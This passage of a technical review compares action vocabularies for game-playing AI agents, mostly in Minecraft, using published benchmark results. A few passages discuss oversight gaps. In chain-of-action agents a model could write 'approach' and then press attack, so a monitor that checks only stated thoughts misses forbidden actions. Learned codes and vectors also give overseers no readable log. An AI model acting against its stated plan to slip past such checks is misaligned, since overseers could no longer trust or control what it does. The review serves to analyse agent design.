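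High scores are more informative, because an agent can't play efficiently without learning the controls quickly. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model reduced unfamiliar games to short logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. An agent that can do this no longer needs the interface to give actions meaningful names, because it can name them itself.

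A much simpler program came closer to isolating the buttons from everything else. StochasticGoose, which won a preview contest in 2025, was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and it used those predictions to explore. It had no instructions or knowledge from text. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, so knowing which buttons do something gets an agent part of the way even when it has little idea why. (The score isn't comparable with the launch results, which came from different games.)

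A direct test of the effect of names would run the same games twice, once with ACTION1 and once with "move up". ARC Prize appears not to have published such a comparison. With the adapter, the best models already score so close to 100% that names could hardly help. The test would be more useful with the standard harness, where a name in the list of available actions would remind the model on every turn what the action does, which it may have forgotten.

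## Minecraft agents trained on different action vocabularies

Most of the comparisons so far tested a model that was already trained, so vocabularies that resembled its earlier training had an advantage. In *OpenHA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate model for each vocabulary. Each one started from the same base, a version of Qwen2-VL with some extra training on questions about *Minecraft*. Qwen2-VL is an open vision-language model, and the version they used has seven billion parameters. *Minecraft* players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials, turn them into tools and fight monsters.

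The test set has more than 800 tasks in three groups. In world tasks, the agent finds something, such as a particular kind of tree, and digs it up or chops it down. In menu tasks, it makes an item at a crafting table or furnace by moving a cursor over small icons. In combat tasks, it kills a given creature. The agent sees only the screen. It attempts each task at least three times, in worlds that were not in its training data.

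### Five vocabularies from the same kind of play

The training data came from recordings of people playing, which captured the screen, key presses and mouse movements at each moment. Wang and colleagues wrote rules that translated stretches of this input into more abstract actions. For example, a stretch in which the player holds W can become "go forward".

| Vocabulary | Example of one action | What turns it into game input |
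|---|---|---|
| Written key presses | `keyDown(keys=(keyboard.left.control, keyboard.w))` | A parser |
| Motion phrases | "Go forward, turn left" | A low-level policy |
| Verb with screen coordinates | `Mine(object='oak_log', position=[100, 200])` | A low-level policy |
| Language skills | "Chop down trees" | A low-level policy |
| Learned codes | One of 15,000 codes with no readable name | A low-level policy |

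The written key presses in the table make the character sprint forward, and a similar command moves the mouse to turn the view. (An action token for each key would do the same job in fewer symbols.) The other four vocabularies need a second, much smaller network. The large model looks at the observation o, which here includes the task, and chooses an abstract action A. The low-level policy then looks at o and A and chooses the primitive action a:

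A ~ π_high(A | o), then a ~ π_low(a | o, A)

The ~ means the model samples the action from a probability distribution. The low-level policy can act for several steps on one A, which reduces the number of calls to the large model.

Each vocabulary divides the work between the two networks differently. A motion phrase specifies how to move but not what to aim at. A language skill specifies the goal and leaves the rest to the low-level policy, which must recognize trees and every other object in its list of skills. With coordinates, the large model finds the object in the picture, and the low-level policy only has to approach or hit whatever is at that point.

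The agent that uses learned codes, rather than hand-written ones, follows the design introduced in *OmniJARVIS* (Wang et al., 2024). An encoder network compresses a short stretch of play into a vector, software replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and a decoder network turns that entry back into key presses. The codes can capture habits that no engineer thought to name, but an overseer can't read them, whereas someone who knows the game can make sense of a log full of ACTION5.

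### How the vocabularies scored

| Average success (%) | World tasks | Menu tasks | Combat tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb with coordinates, two-level | 37.1 | 6.7 | 26.5 |
| Motion phrases, two-level | 27.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Learned codes, two-level | 24.4 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Language skills, two-level | 11.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Written key presses | 27.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 |
| Combined agent (OpenHA) | 30.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 |

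Wang and colleagues say coordinates lead in the world and in combat because they tie each action to a visible object, which draws on the base model's skill at finding things in pictures. This helps less when the target is off screen. The agent then falls back on a general "explore" action, while an agent with motion phrases can turn left. But motion phrases can't name a target, and Wang and colleagues say this is why agents using them scored 0% in menus, where success depends on clicking one icon among many.

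Some vocabularies that were weak overall did best on individual tasks. Motion phrases succeeded almost every time at killing a sheep, although they managed only 4.3% in combat overall. Language skills, the worst vocabulary in world tasks, reached 95% at chopping down trees. A 95% rate requires about twenty runs, so it didn't come from just a few lucky ones. Nearly every game of *Minecraft* begins with chopping wood, so the low-level policy had presumably been trained on many examples of it.

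Success rates vary widely between tasks. The coordinate agent's standard deviation in world tasks is 38.5 points, larger than its average, because it nearly always succeeds at some tasks and never at others. The average itself is less uncertain. If the three groups are about equal in size, with some 270 tasks each, its standard error is 38.5 / √270, or about 2.3 points. The ten-point lead of coordinates over motion phrases in world tasks is therefore probably real, but the order of motion phrases, written key presses and learned codes could be due to chance.

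### Weak vocabulary or weak low-level policy?

Each two-level agent has its own separately trained low-level policy, so a bad score can come from the action vocabulary or from that policy, as with the drawers in the SayCan kitchen.

The coordinate agent relies on ROCKET-1, an earlier *Minecraft* network, according to CraftJarvis' *OpenHA*, the research team's released code. A program called SAM2 outlines the chosen object in the picture, and ROCKET-1 goes after it. Wang and colleagues also tested the original ROCKET-1 system, which is directed by a general model with 72 billion parameters. It scored 18.9% in world tasks, 0% in menus and 27.9% in combat. The coordinate agent's smaller model, which was trained on *Minecraft*, nearly doubled the score in world tasks but made little difference in combat or menus. ROCKET-1 itself appears to limit the coordinate agent in menus.

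The combined agent provides better evidence for this. It can write coordinates and then the key presses itself, without ROCKET-1, and in that format it scored 35.1% in menus, against the two-level agent's 6.7%. With motion phrases followed by key presses, it scored 29.5%, against the two-level agent's 0%. Motion phrases can be of some use in menus, since CraftJarvis's examples include "cursor move left and down". However, the combined agent scored 32.5% in menus with key presses alone, so the abstract actions added little or nothing there. The two-level scores in menus are poor evidence about the vocabularies because they mostly show that the low-level policies couldn't operate menus.

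The large models in the two-level agents also trained on fewer tokens, about 1.6 billion compared with about 3.6 billion for the agent that writes out key presses.

### Chain of action

Wang and colleagues' way around the low-level policy is *chain of action*. The model writes the abstract action as a thought and then, in the same answer, the key presses:

P(A, a | o) = P(A | o) · P(a | o, A)

The factor P(A | o) is the probability of the thought given the observation, and P(a | o, A) is the probability of the key presses given both. The equation is the chain rule, which holds for any two events, so it doesn't by itself imply any improvement. Splitting the problem may help if the two smaller steps are easier to learn than going directly from picture to keys.

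A model told to chop down a tree might first write `Attack(object=oak_log, coordinate=[100, 200])`. An x-coordinate of 100 is well to the left of the middle of the picture, which makes the next steps, turning left and pressing W, almost automatic. The researchers taught the model to do this by training it first on separate examples of abstract actions and key presses, and then, for a much shorter time, on examples that contained both.

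The main drawback is lower speed, because the large model now writes every key press as well as the thought. With motion phrases, the agent slowed from 3.75 to 0.98 frames per second, and with coordinates from 5.61 to 1.22. *Minecraft* runs at 20 steps per second, but the benchmark measures run length in game steps, not seconds, so slow answers don't lower the score as they would in a real-time fight.

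Wang and colleagues report that success in combat with motion phrases rose from 4.3% to 25.6%, but two tables in the paper conflict on the second figure. The table on speed lists 25.6% for an agent that learned motion phrases. A later table lists the same score, with the same spread and number of steps, for the combined agent, and only 15.8% for the motion-phrase specialist. The later table is probably right, because the paper's main results also list another of the disputed scores, 30.1% in world tasks, for the combined agent. If so, chain of action raised combat success from 4.3% to 15.8%, and the rest of the gain came from training on other vocabularies.

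The discrepancy reverses the conclusion for coordinates. In the speed table, the combat score rose slightly, from 26.5% to 27.4%, but the specialist in the later table scored 14.8%, a large fall. Its score in world tasks also fell, from 37.1% to 24.9%. This makes sense if chain of action mainly replaces the low-level policy. It helped motion phrases in combat, where the policy was poor, and hurt coordinates, where ROCKET-1 worked well.

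Chain of action also changes what an overseer can control. In a two-level agent, an executor can block `Attack(object='villager')` before it reaches the low-level policy. With chain of action, only the key presses reach the game. The executor can still withhold them after a forbidden thought, but nothing guarantees that the keys match the thought. A model could write "approach" and then hold down the attack button. The log is easier to read than a list of bare key presses, but a rule that checks only the thoughts can miss forbidden actions.

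### Is a mixture best?

The combined agent was trained on written key presses, motion phrases and coordinates. Wang and colleagues present it as the new state of the art and conclude that an agent should learn several vocabularies instead of one. It performs best overall in their results, with the highest scores in menus and combat, but the two-level coordinate agent scores higher in world tasks, 37.1% to 30.1%.

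The combined agent's headline scores also come from different output formats. The 30.1% matches its result with coordinates followed by key presses, while the menu and combat scores match its results with key presses alone. The paper reports a standard deviation of 13.9 points for the 30.1%, which is smaller than chance alone would normally produce with three runs per task. Wang and colleagues may not have calculated all their spreads the same way, so it's hard to put an exact margin of error on the gap.

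The comparison between the specialists and the combined agent is more informative because both have to answer in the same format. Each cell lists the specialist's score first.

| Format during play | World tasks (%) | Menu tasks (%) | Combat tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses only | 27.0 / 27.5 | 25.8 / 32.5 | 10.0 / 31.9 |
| Motion phrase, then key presses | 31.2 / 24.8 | – / 29.5 | 15.8 / 25.6 |
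| Coordinates, then key presses | 24.9 / 30.1 | – / 35.1 | 14.8 / 29.8 |

When the two agents output only key presses, they had the same action vocabulary and almost the same amount of training, about 3.6 billion tokens each. Yet the combined agent succeeded three times as often in combat. Learning to mark a zombie's position on the screen may have taught the model to notice zombies, which would help even when it never writes a coordinate during play. World tasks showed no such benefit overall, and the specialist in motion phrases did better on them. The results are stronger evidence for training on several vocabularies than for using several during play.

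### Letting the model choose at every step

Much of the same team then trained an agent, CrossHA, to choose its action vocabulary as it plays (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*). CrossHA can use a motion phrase for one step, coordinates for the next and raw key presses after that.

The model first learned to produce all three kinds of action. It then practiced on single moments from human play and earned a reward whenever its action, translated into key presses, matched what the person had done. The choice of vocabulary didn't affect the reward, so the model could settle on whichever one gave it the right keys most reliably. Finally, it played 30 tasks from start to finish and learned to maximize

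r − λl

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the number of tokens the model wrote, and λ sets the price of a token. When two vocabularies work equally well, the penalty favors the shorter one.

CrossHA chose sensibly among its action types. When hunting a sheep, it mostly used motion phrases to look around, a mix of motion phrases, coordinates and raw keys to approach, and coordinates and raw keys to attack. When making an enchanting table, it opened the recipe book with raw keys, since those steps are always the same, and then used coordinates to select the right icon.

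He and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train agents with a single vocabulary on complete tasks, which *OpenHA* had not done. The first four columns give success on tasks outside the training set.

| Success (%) | World | Crafting | Combat | All unseen tasks | The 30 training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw key presses | 28.9 | 69.8 | 28.4 | 42.4 | 70.1 |
| Coordinates | 27.2 | 57.2 | 33.9 | 39.4 | 52.6 |
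| Motion phrases | 41.5 | 49.0 | 26.8 | 39.1 | 61.9 |
| Mixture (CrossHA) | 40.0 | 78.8 | 28.4 | 49.1 | 68.8 |
| Mixture without the single-moment practice | 39.0 | 58.0 | 22.2 | 39.7 | 54.5 |

Raw key presses did slightly better than the mixture on the training tasks, but the mixture led by almost seven points on unseen tasks. This lead came from crafting and from having no very weak task group, since motion phrases still did slightly better on tasks in the world and coordinates did better in combat. Without the single-moment practice, the mixture fell behind raw key presses, so having three vocabularies helped only after the model had learned when to use each. Motion phrases, which scored 0% in menus in *OpenHA*, reached 49% in crafting.

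The comparison has flaws. The specialists in motion phrases and coordinates started from only part of the mixture's data. An appendix lists OpenHA as the starting model, so the specialists may already have been trained on the other vocabularies. The paper's main table also gives CrossHA 45.1% in combat, against the 28.4% shown here. The main table covers all the tasks, including ten combat tasks from the training set, but those ten can't account for such a gap if the group contains a few hundred. With the higher figure, the mixture would lead in combat as well.

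*DeepHA* (2026) extends the chain from one abstract thought to several levels, ranging from language skills down to motor controls. Longer chains fill the model's context, so the agent compresses its history, which cuts the context by about 75% with no reported loss in performance. The reported advantage is clearest in tasks that need planning over many steps.

### Abstractions that disappear before play

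*3A-VLA* (2026), from researchers at Tencent and Zhejiang University, uses abstraction only during training. Its model learns to predict key presses and mouse movements, along with two summaries of each situation. The first is a short list of keywords for the intention, and the second is an eight-by-eight map of the screen that marks each cell with up to two categories (person, vehicle, cover, item or other). Another network estimates how well the two summaries fit together and gives more weight to the human player's action when they do. For example, if the task is to attack someone and nobody is in view, the player's next mouse movement may teach the model little about attacking.

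The agent scored 33.5% in world tasks, 34.8% in menus and 35.4% in combat, a little above the combined OpenHA agent in each group. In world tasks, it scored lower than the two-level coordinate agent's 37.1%, a score the paper leaves out of its comparison.

On a smaller set of 30 tasks, the researchers also changed when the model writes the summaries.

| Order of output | Success | Seconds per step |
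|---|---|---|
| Key presses only | 40.4% | 1.1 |
| Intention, then key presses | 39.9% | 1.3 |
| Intention and map, then key presses | 37.6% | 3.2 |

Writing the summaries first made play almost three times slower and, if anything, slightly worse. This fits poorly with the case for chain of action, although a map of the screen is a different kind of thought from an action such as "approach the sheep". It fits better with the *OpenHA* result that training on several vocabularies improved an agent that wrote only key presses. On the same 30 tasks, training with both the summaries and the weighting raised success from 24.6% to 40.4%, so the model can benefit from an abstraction without writing it during play, though the overseer then has no readable log.

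### Key presses with better training

The version of *OpenHA* at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 still concludes that no action vocabulary is best for everything. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) makes the choice look less important. It gave the same base model only keyboard and mouse actions, trained it on human play, and then added reinforcement learning on only eight tasks.

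| Average success (%) | Output during play | World | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate agent, Wang and colleagues | Coordinates | 37.1 | 6.7 | 26.5 |
| Combined agent, Wang and colleagues | Key presses, sometimes after a thought | 30.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| CrossHA, He and colleagues | A choice of three | 40.0 | 78.8 | 28.4 or 45.1 |
| *3A-VLA* | Key presses | 33.5 | 34.8 | 35.4 |
| GROW, Wu and colleagues | Key presses | 59.6 | 68.4 | 49.0 |

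Wu and colleagues did not compare GROW with CrossHA. CrossHA remains ahead in menus, while GROW leads by a wide margin in world tasks and by a smaller one in combat. On tasks outside the eight, the same agent's success rate in menus more than tripled after reinforcement learning, from 21.3% to 68.2%, with no change to the vocabulary. Its success rates in the other two groups rose from 41.9% to 59.2% and from 19.8% to 47.5%.

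Long runs of key presses are hard to learn from because the reward arrives only at the end, when it's unclear which of hundreds of small choices mattered. Composite actions are one remedy, since they leave fewer choices. GROW keeps the small choices and spreads the reward backwards over them. If a run succeeds after H decisions, decision number t receives

γ^(H − t)

where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.995, a decision made 100 steps before the end still gets 61% of the reward. With γ = 0.9, it gets about 0.003%, and the early steps of a recipe teach the model almost nothing. In the experiments, lowering γ from 0.995 to 0.9 cut success in menus from 68.4% to 34.9%, but success in combat, where runs are shorter, only from 49.0% to 45.1%.

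GROW also learned to handle a situation that had seemed to call for motion phrases. In one test, a witch starts outside the field of view, so the agent has to look around before it can attack. GROW succeeded half the time with plain mouse movements, while the version without reinforcement learning and JARVIS-VLA, an older key-press agent, never did. GROW's actions aren't completely primitive, however, because each answer covers four game steps, or a fifth of a second. The model therefore makes a quarter as many decisions as it would if it answered at every step.

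Wu and colleagues copied the older agents' scores from earlier papers and may have given their own agents more time. The weakest agents in *OpenHA* average just under 400 steps, so the limit there was probably about 400, whereas an agent that Wu and colleagues trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, averages 580 steps in menus. A longer limit would give an agent more chances to recover from mistakes, but it can't easily explain why GROW was faster in world tasks, where it averaged 128 steps and the coordinate agent averaged 290.

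Nobody appears to have applied GROW's training to an agent that uses coordinates or a mixture of action types. He et al. found that a mixture generalized better than raw keys when both were trained with reinforcement learning, so a mixture might improve GROW too. But that advantage was about seven points, while GROW's training added between 17 and 47 points on unseen tasks.

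## Keyboard and mouse as one vocabulary for every game

With the right training, key presses work well in *Minecraft*. Researchers at ByteDance propose keyboard and mouse input as a single action vocabulary for every computer game.

*Game-TARS* (2025) makes the fullest case for keyboard and mouse input. Commands written for *Minecraft* are useless in a racing game, so somebody has to design a new set for each game, program it and label training data. Even general actions on windows and buttons differ between operating systems. Keyboard and mouse input works in every computer game because people use it to play. Recordings of people playing can also serve as training data without rules that translate holding down W into "go forward". *Lumine* (2025) points out that commercial games usually have no programming interface, so an agent has to use the keyboard and mouse in most of them anyway.

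The Game-TARS agent needs only three basic operations: mouseMove(dx, dy), mouseClick(button) and keyPress(keys). This shared vocabulary let its developers pool more than 20,000 hours of play from hundreds of games. Adding general text, images and records of other computer work brought the training data to over 500 billion tokens.

### The price of small actions

Lumine, another ByteDance agent, plays the open-world role-playing game *Genshin Impact* in real time, writing five outputs per second. It finished the first act of the story in 56 minutes, or about 16,800 outputs, slightly more than Jev needed for all of *Pokémon Red*. By the p^N calculation, an agent with 99.9% accuracy per output would have about one chance in 20 million of getting that far without a mistake, so Lumine must recover from nearly all of its mistakes.

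Small actions are also repetitive. In the Game-TARS data, more than 90% of actions repeat the one before, so a model can do well in training by copying its last action without ever learning when to let go of W. The researchers therefore gave the k-th identical action in a row a weight of

γ^(k − 1), with γ = 1/2

so that ten identical actions count for about two instead of ten. They compared models trained with and without this weighting. It lowered the model's accuracy at predicting human actions from 59% to 47% overall, but raised it from 12% to 39% at the moments when the action changed. Success in *Minecraft* combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%, with smaller gains in other tasks.

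Speed is another constraint. Lumine has 200 milliseconds to produce each output, and its first keys are ready after about 114 milliseconds. The executor starts pressing them while the model generates the rest. A model with seven billion parameters needs four data-center GPUs and a good deal of engineering to run this fast.

The game has changed by the time an action takes effect. A version of Lumine without memory of its recent actions would move the cursor towards a button, receive a screenshot from before the movement, and move the cursor again, past the button. It completed 8 of 15 attempts at parts of the first act, while the version with memory completed 14. Memory helps in other ways too, so the delay probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

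### Turning a mouse movement into a token

A player can walk, jump, attack and turn at once, so there are many possible combinations of inputs. VPT, a *Minecraft* agent that OpenAI trained on human play in 2022, had more than 8,400 button combinations and 121 camera movements (eleven horizontal times eleven vertical). A single list of every pairing would have over a million entries, most of which would rarely occur in the training data.

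A language model can avoid this list by writing the parts of an action one after another. If b is the choice of buttons, y the vertical mouse movement, x the horizontal one and o the observation, then

P(b, y, x | o) = P(b | o) · P(y | o, b) · P(x | o, b, y)

With 21 settings per axis, 42 tokens cover all 441 mouse movements. The model can choose buttons the same way, for example by first picking forward, back or neither, and then whether to jump. Because each choice depends on the earlier ones, the model can still learn which actions go together, such as sprinting and moving forward. However, every action takes several tokens.

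Mouse movement also has to be rounded to fit a limited number of tokens. Equal steps would suit it badly, since aiming requires fine control over small movements, while a rough value will do for a large turn. Several *Minecraft* agents therefore use *mu-law* encoding, which also has a long history in telephone audio:

F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(1 + μ|x| / m) / ln(1 + μ)

Here x is the displacement, sgn(x) is its sign, m is the largest displacement allowed in one action, and μ sets how much extra resolution small movements get. The result lies between −1 and 1. Rounding it to the nearest tenth gives 21 possible values, or bins.

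Suppose that m is 10 degrees, μ is 10, and the player turns 3 degrees to the right:

F(3) = ln(1 + 10 × 3/10) / ln(11) = 1.386 / 2.398 = 0.578

This rounds to 0.6, which is bin 17 if the bins are numbered from 1 at the far left to 21 at the far right. To carry out the action, the executor reverses the formula:

x = (m / μ) · ((1 + μ)^0.6 − 1) = 11^0.6 − 1 ≈ 3.2 degrees

In *Minecraft*, the agent chooses camera turns from a set of unevenly spaced bins. The bins next to the center stand for turns of only 0.27 degrees, so the agent can nearly correct a turn that goes 0.2 degrees too far. If the bins were evenly spaced one degree apart, even a correction of 0.4 degrees would round to zero. The two bins at each edge stand for turns of 7.7 and 10 degrees. With the largest, a 90-degree turn takes nine actions, or just under half a second at the game's 20 steps per second.

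In *TaskFrame*, Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does better without bins. They trained two controllers that differed only in how they produced camera movements. One assigned probabilities to bins and took the weighted average. The other used *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a plausible movement. Flow matching reduced the average horizontal error from 2.1 to 1.7 degrees and the vertical error from 1.2 to 1.0.

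Rounding may not be the main reason, though. If a player could pass a tree on the left or the right, averaging the two movements would steer the agent into the tree. An agent that picks a single bin avoids this problem. The test measured agreement with recorded human play, so it doesn't show how many more tasks an agent would complete.

### Reserved tokens or ordinary text

In *JARVIS-VLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the 51 least-used tokens in a model's vocabulary and gave them new meanings as keys, buttons and mouse movements. JARVIS-VLA is a *vision-language-action model*, one that takes in images and text and outputs control signals. It writes the keys first, then the vertical camera movement, then the horizontal one. (The paper's main text counts 22 mouse tokens and 29 others, while its appendix describes 42 mouse bins, which would leave only nine tokens for everything else.)

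Li and colleagues kept this encoding fixed and varied what the model learned before its final training on each task. All three versions started from Qwen2-VL, and each task had at least 30 attempts.

| Earlier training | Mining | Killing | Crafting | Smelting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 79% | 84% | 60% | 7% |
| More recordings of play | 75% | 86% | 65% | 29% |
| *Minecraft* facts, image questions and locating objects | 88% | 95% | 77% | 70% |

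With the same 51 tokens, the model went from almost never smelting an item to succeeding most of the time, because it had learned more about the game and about where things are on the screen. The best older agent in the comparison succeeded at smelting 33% of the time.

Lumine adds no tokens for keys. It writes their ordinary names, and its developers argue that a language model already knows a good deal about what W and Shift do in games. Reserved tokens throw this knowledge away, while code such as `keyDown(...)` keeps it but takes too long to write. An output might look like this:

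```
40 0 0 ; W ; W ; W ; W ; W F ; F
```

The first three numbers are the horizontal and vertical mouse movement and the scroll wheel. Each of the six groups that follow covers 33 milliseconds and can contain up to four keys. A key stays down until it is missing from a group, so the format can distinguish a tap from a long press, which often do different things in a game. In this example, the character turns right while walking forward, then stops and presses F to interact with something. Mouse movements can be any whole number between −1,000 and 1,000, so they don't need to fit into 21 bins.

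The argument for using ordinary names instead of reserved tokens is plausible, especially when training data is scarce, but the main experiments in *Lumine* don't compare the two. Lumine first trained on 1,731 hours of human play, which is probably enough to learn from scratch what the W key does. It then trained on 200 hours of play paired with instructions and 15 hours annotated with the reasons for a player's decisions.

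After this training, Lumine finished the first act in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 78 for people new to the game and 53 for experts, who had played the same part within the previous week. The next two acts took Lumine 4.7 hours and experts 3.6. Lumine also beat general-purpose models that used named functions on short, simple tasks, but those models had no training on the game, so the comparison is weak evidence about the vocabularies.

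### One mouse with two jobs

The same mouse movement turns the camera when the player is walking around and moves a cursor when a menu is open. In *HISTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) suspected that using the same tokens for both would confuse a model, so their *Minecraft* agent, HiSTEVE, has one set of mouse tokens for looking around and another for menus. Both sets decode to the same physical mouse movements.

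Tang and colleagues ran the clearest test of encoding among these systems. They kept the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the training stages the same and changed how the model represents the two situations. They also tried giving each situation its own settings in the layers that rescale the model's internal values.

| Version | MineStudio, 20 short tasks | OpenHA tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
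| Everything shared | 41.1% | 26.6% | 3.6% |
| Separate rescaling | 57.3% | 31.0% | 7.1% |
| Separate mouse tokens | 61.9% | 32.6% | 10.7% |
| Both | 80.7% | 37.7% | 14.3% |

Separate mouse tokens alone added 20.8 percentage points on MineStudio, far more than named actions added in GameWorld. The mouse tokens helped about as much outside menus as inside them. On the much larger set of OpenHA tasks, the gain was 6 points.

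The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Each pass through MineStudio has only 60 attempts, and although Tang and colleagues averaged repeated passes, they tested only one trained model for each version, so retraining could give different numbers. The separate tokens also come with a marker at the start of each action that indicates whether the task is a menu task, and this marker may account for part of the gain. HiSTEVE gets this information from the type of its assigned task. In a new game, somebody would have to sort the tasks or teach the model to recognize menus, which makes a universal vocabulary slightly less appealing.

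The complete HiSTEVE agent, with GPT-4o as its planner, scored 85.0% on MineStudio, compared with 65.0% for the best OpenHA agent. On the OpenHA tasks, its lead was negligible, 37.4% to 36.8%, and it scored lower on the menu tasks. Tang and colleagues call their results state of the art, but they didn't compare HiSTEVE with GROW, whose reported scores were higher in all three groups of OpenHA tasks.

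The harness made the biggest difference on long tasks. With the same trained controller, success rose from 10.7% to 25.0% when the harness checked whether each step had worked and made a new plan if it hadn't, instead of moving on after a fixed time.

### Planning once and acting on every frame

HiSTEVE's controller is a large model that runs for every action, whereas TaskFrame runs its large model, which has nine billion parameters, only once per task. This model looks at the screen and splits the instruction into a list of steps. It outputs a special token after each step in the list, and its internal state at that token becomes a vector representing the step. A much smaller network takes the vector and the latest frames and chooses keys and mouse movements 20 times per second.

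In *Minecraft*, TaskFrame killed the specified creature in 51% of attempts, compared with 31% for JARVIS-VLA and at most 15% for older agents. Each average is based on 144 attempts. TaskFrame's 20-point lead over JARVIS-VLA is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. In mining, JARVIS-VLA succeeded every time and TaskFrame 96% of the time.

JARVIS-VLA scored 95% on killing tasks in its own paper but 60% in the HiSTEVE comparison. Li and colleagues had given their models extra training for each task they tested. The creatures, starting positions and time limits can also differ, so percentages from these papers aren't directly comparable.

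Wang, Pu and colleagues also tested whether the small network uses its goal. Success fell from 51% to 25% with an empty goal and to 13% with a wrong one. The network still succeeded fairly often with an empty goal because every creature nearby was a valid target.

The planner writes readable steps such as "attack the sheep", but the small network receives only the vectors, so an overseer who reads the steps doesn't see the input that drives the keys. When the researchers sent the text instead, predictions of human play became slightly worse, and the score for key presses fell from 0.27 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. That loss may be acceptable to a developer who wants to check or edit instructions before they take effect.

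TaskFrame can't detect when it has finished a step, so an outside program has to move it on to the next goal. It also doesn't make a new plan after a failure. It uses universal inputs but was tested only in *Minecraft*, so its results provide no evidence about other games.

### What training on other games adds

*Game-TARS* tests the main argument for a universal vocabulary, that it lets an agent learn from many games at once. The researchers trained *Minecraft* agents with two vocabularies, one made up of actions aimed at visible objects or positions on the screen and the other of plain keyboard and mouse input.

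With little data, the screen-based actions did better than keyboard and mouse input because the original model was already good at finding things in pictures. With much more *Minecraft* data, keyboard and mouse input nearly matched them. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games then raised the success rate with keyboard and mouse from 42% to 65%, and adding general image tasks and records of other computer work raised it to 72%.

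This is good evidence that experience from other games helps, but weaker evidence that keyboard and mouse input is the better vocabulary, because the screen-based agent didn't get the same additional data. The researchers explain that converting recordings from hundreds of games into screen-based actions takes a lot of work. Avoiding that work is a practical advantage of keyboard and mouse, but it doesn't show which vocabulary would perform better if both agents had the same data.

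On more than 800 *Minecraft* tasks, the Game-TARS agents also beat earlier ones:

| Agent | World | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, an earlier ByteDance agent | 42.1% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| Game-TARS, built on a Qwen model, game data only | 50.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% |
| Game-TARS mini, built on a ByteDance model, all data | 72.0% | 55.4% | 66.1% |

The two Game-TARS versions have the same action vocabulary, but the mini version scored 16 to 28 points higher. The gap must come from its different base model and broader training data. GROW still scored higher in menus, but lower in the other two groups.

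Training on many games also gives the model habits that may not suit a new one. If the prompt for a new game assigned jumping to the up arrow, the model might still press the space bar, because that is the jump key in so many other games. The researchers therefore shuffled the keys during the last phase of training and explained the changes in the prompt. For example, X might replace W for walking forward. The model then had to read the prompt instead of relying on memory.

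They did something similar with the mouse. Sensitivity settings differ between games, so the same movement can turn the camera a little in one and a lot in another. During training, they multiplied all the mouse movements in a recording by a random factor, so the model had to infer the scale from the effects of its earlier movements. They ignored its mistakes in the first few steps, before it had enough movements to infer the scale from. The main experiments don't include a version without these measures, so it isn't clear how much each one contributes.

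### How general are these agents?

The researchers tried Lumine on three games it had not trained on, with no changes to its prompt.

| Game | Lumine | People new to the game |
|---|---|---|
| *Wuthering Waves*, first two missions | 107 minutes | 101 minutes |
| *Honkai: Star Rail*, first chapter and start of the second | 7 hours | 4.7 hours |
| *Black Myth: Wukong* | Basic movement and fighting, no longer tasks completed | – |

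The result in *Wuthering Waves* is impressive, particularly because the game came out after the data for Lumine's base model was collected. But the average human times come from only five experienced players, some of whom read the dialogue or looked for treasure, so the times reflect play style as well as skill.

*Wuthering Waves* also resembles *Genshin Impact* closely in its controls, combat and structure. The less a game had in common with *Genshin Impact*, the worse Lumine did, and some of its difficulties came from keys that do different things in different games. In *Genshin Impact*, the number keys switch between characters and Q triggers a character's most powerful attack. In *Honkai: Star Rail*, where the characters take turns, Q is the normal attack and the number keys trigger the powerful ones, which the player has to confirm with the space bar. Lumine never learned this step and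 sometimes got through a fight because it happened to press the right keys. It lost the last battle of the chapter several times, then lowered the difficulty and narrowly won.

Other mistakes came from what Lumine had learned about the world of *Genshin Impact*. It kept trying to jump across gaps in *Honkai: Star Rail*, which has no jumping. In *Black Myth: Wukong*, the health display disappears while the player explores, and Lumine mistook the realistic scenery for a cutscene and waited for it to end.

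Game-TARS addresses changing keys more directly, but its tests on new games were much shorter. In four browser games, the agent received the basic rules and a description of the controls, and the game paused while it was thinking. Its best result from at least five attempts beat the best result from at least four human beginners in two games, one about jumping and one about flying a plane. Two of the tests lasted only 20 seconds. In ViZDoom, a research environment based on the shooting game *Doom*, it outperformed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost all of the four maps. These results show that it can learn simple controls quickly, but not that it could finish an unfamiliar game.

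Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from late 2025, builds on Gemini models and also plays through the screen, keyboard and mouse. In games it wasn't trained on, including the Viking survival game *ASKA* and a research version of *Minecraft*, it completed more tasks than the first SIMA, which researchers had tested mainly on short tasks. Its developers acknowledge that precise control through keyboard and mouse is still hard.

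A mistake by Lumine shows how much can depend on that precision. In a region of *Genshin Impact* that was not in its training data, it accidentally switched off the marker that guides the player to the next part of the story. It opened the right menu to restore the marker but moved the mouse slightly while clicking, so the game registered a drag instead of a click. Lumine continued as if the click had worked, closed the menu and wandered around the map for about two hours. A named action such as track_quest() would have avoided this mistake, but someone would have had to write one for this game.

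Universal inputs are also hard to restrict. In *Minecraft*, the same mouse button breaks blocks and hits villagers, so an executor must detect what the character is pointing at to forbid attacks but still allow mining. A developer would have to build that check separately for each game.

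## Acting through programs in Minecraft and World of Warcraft

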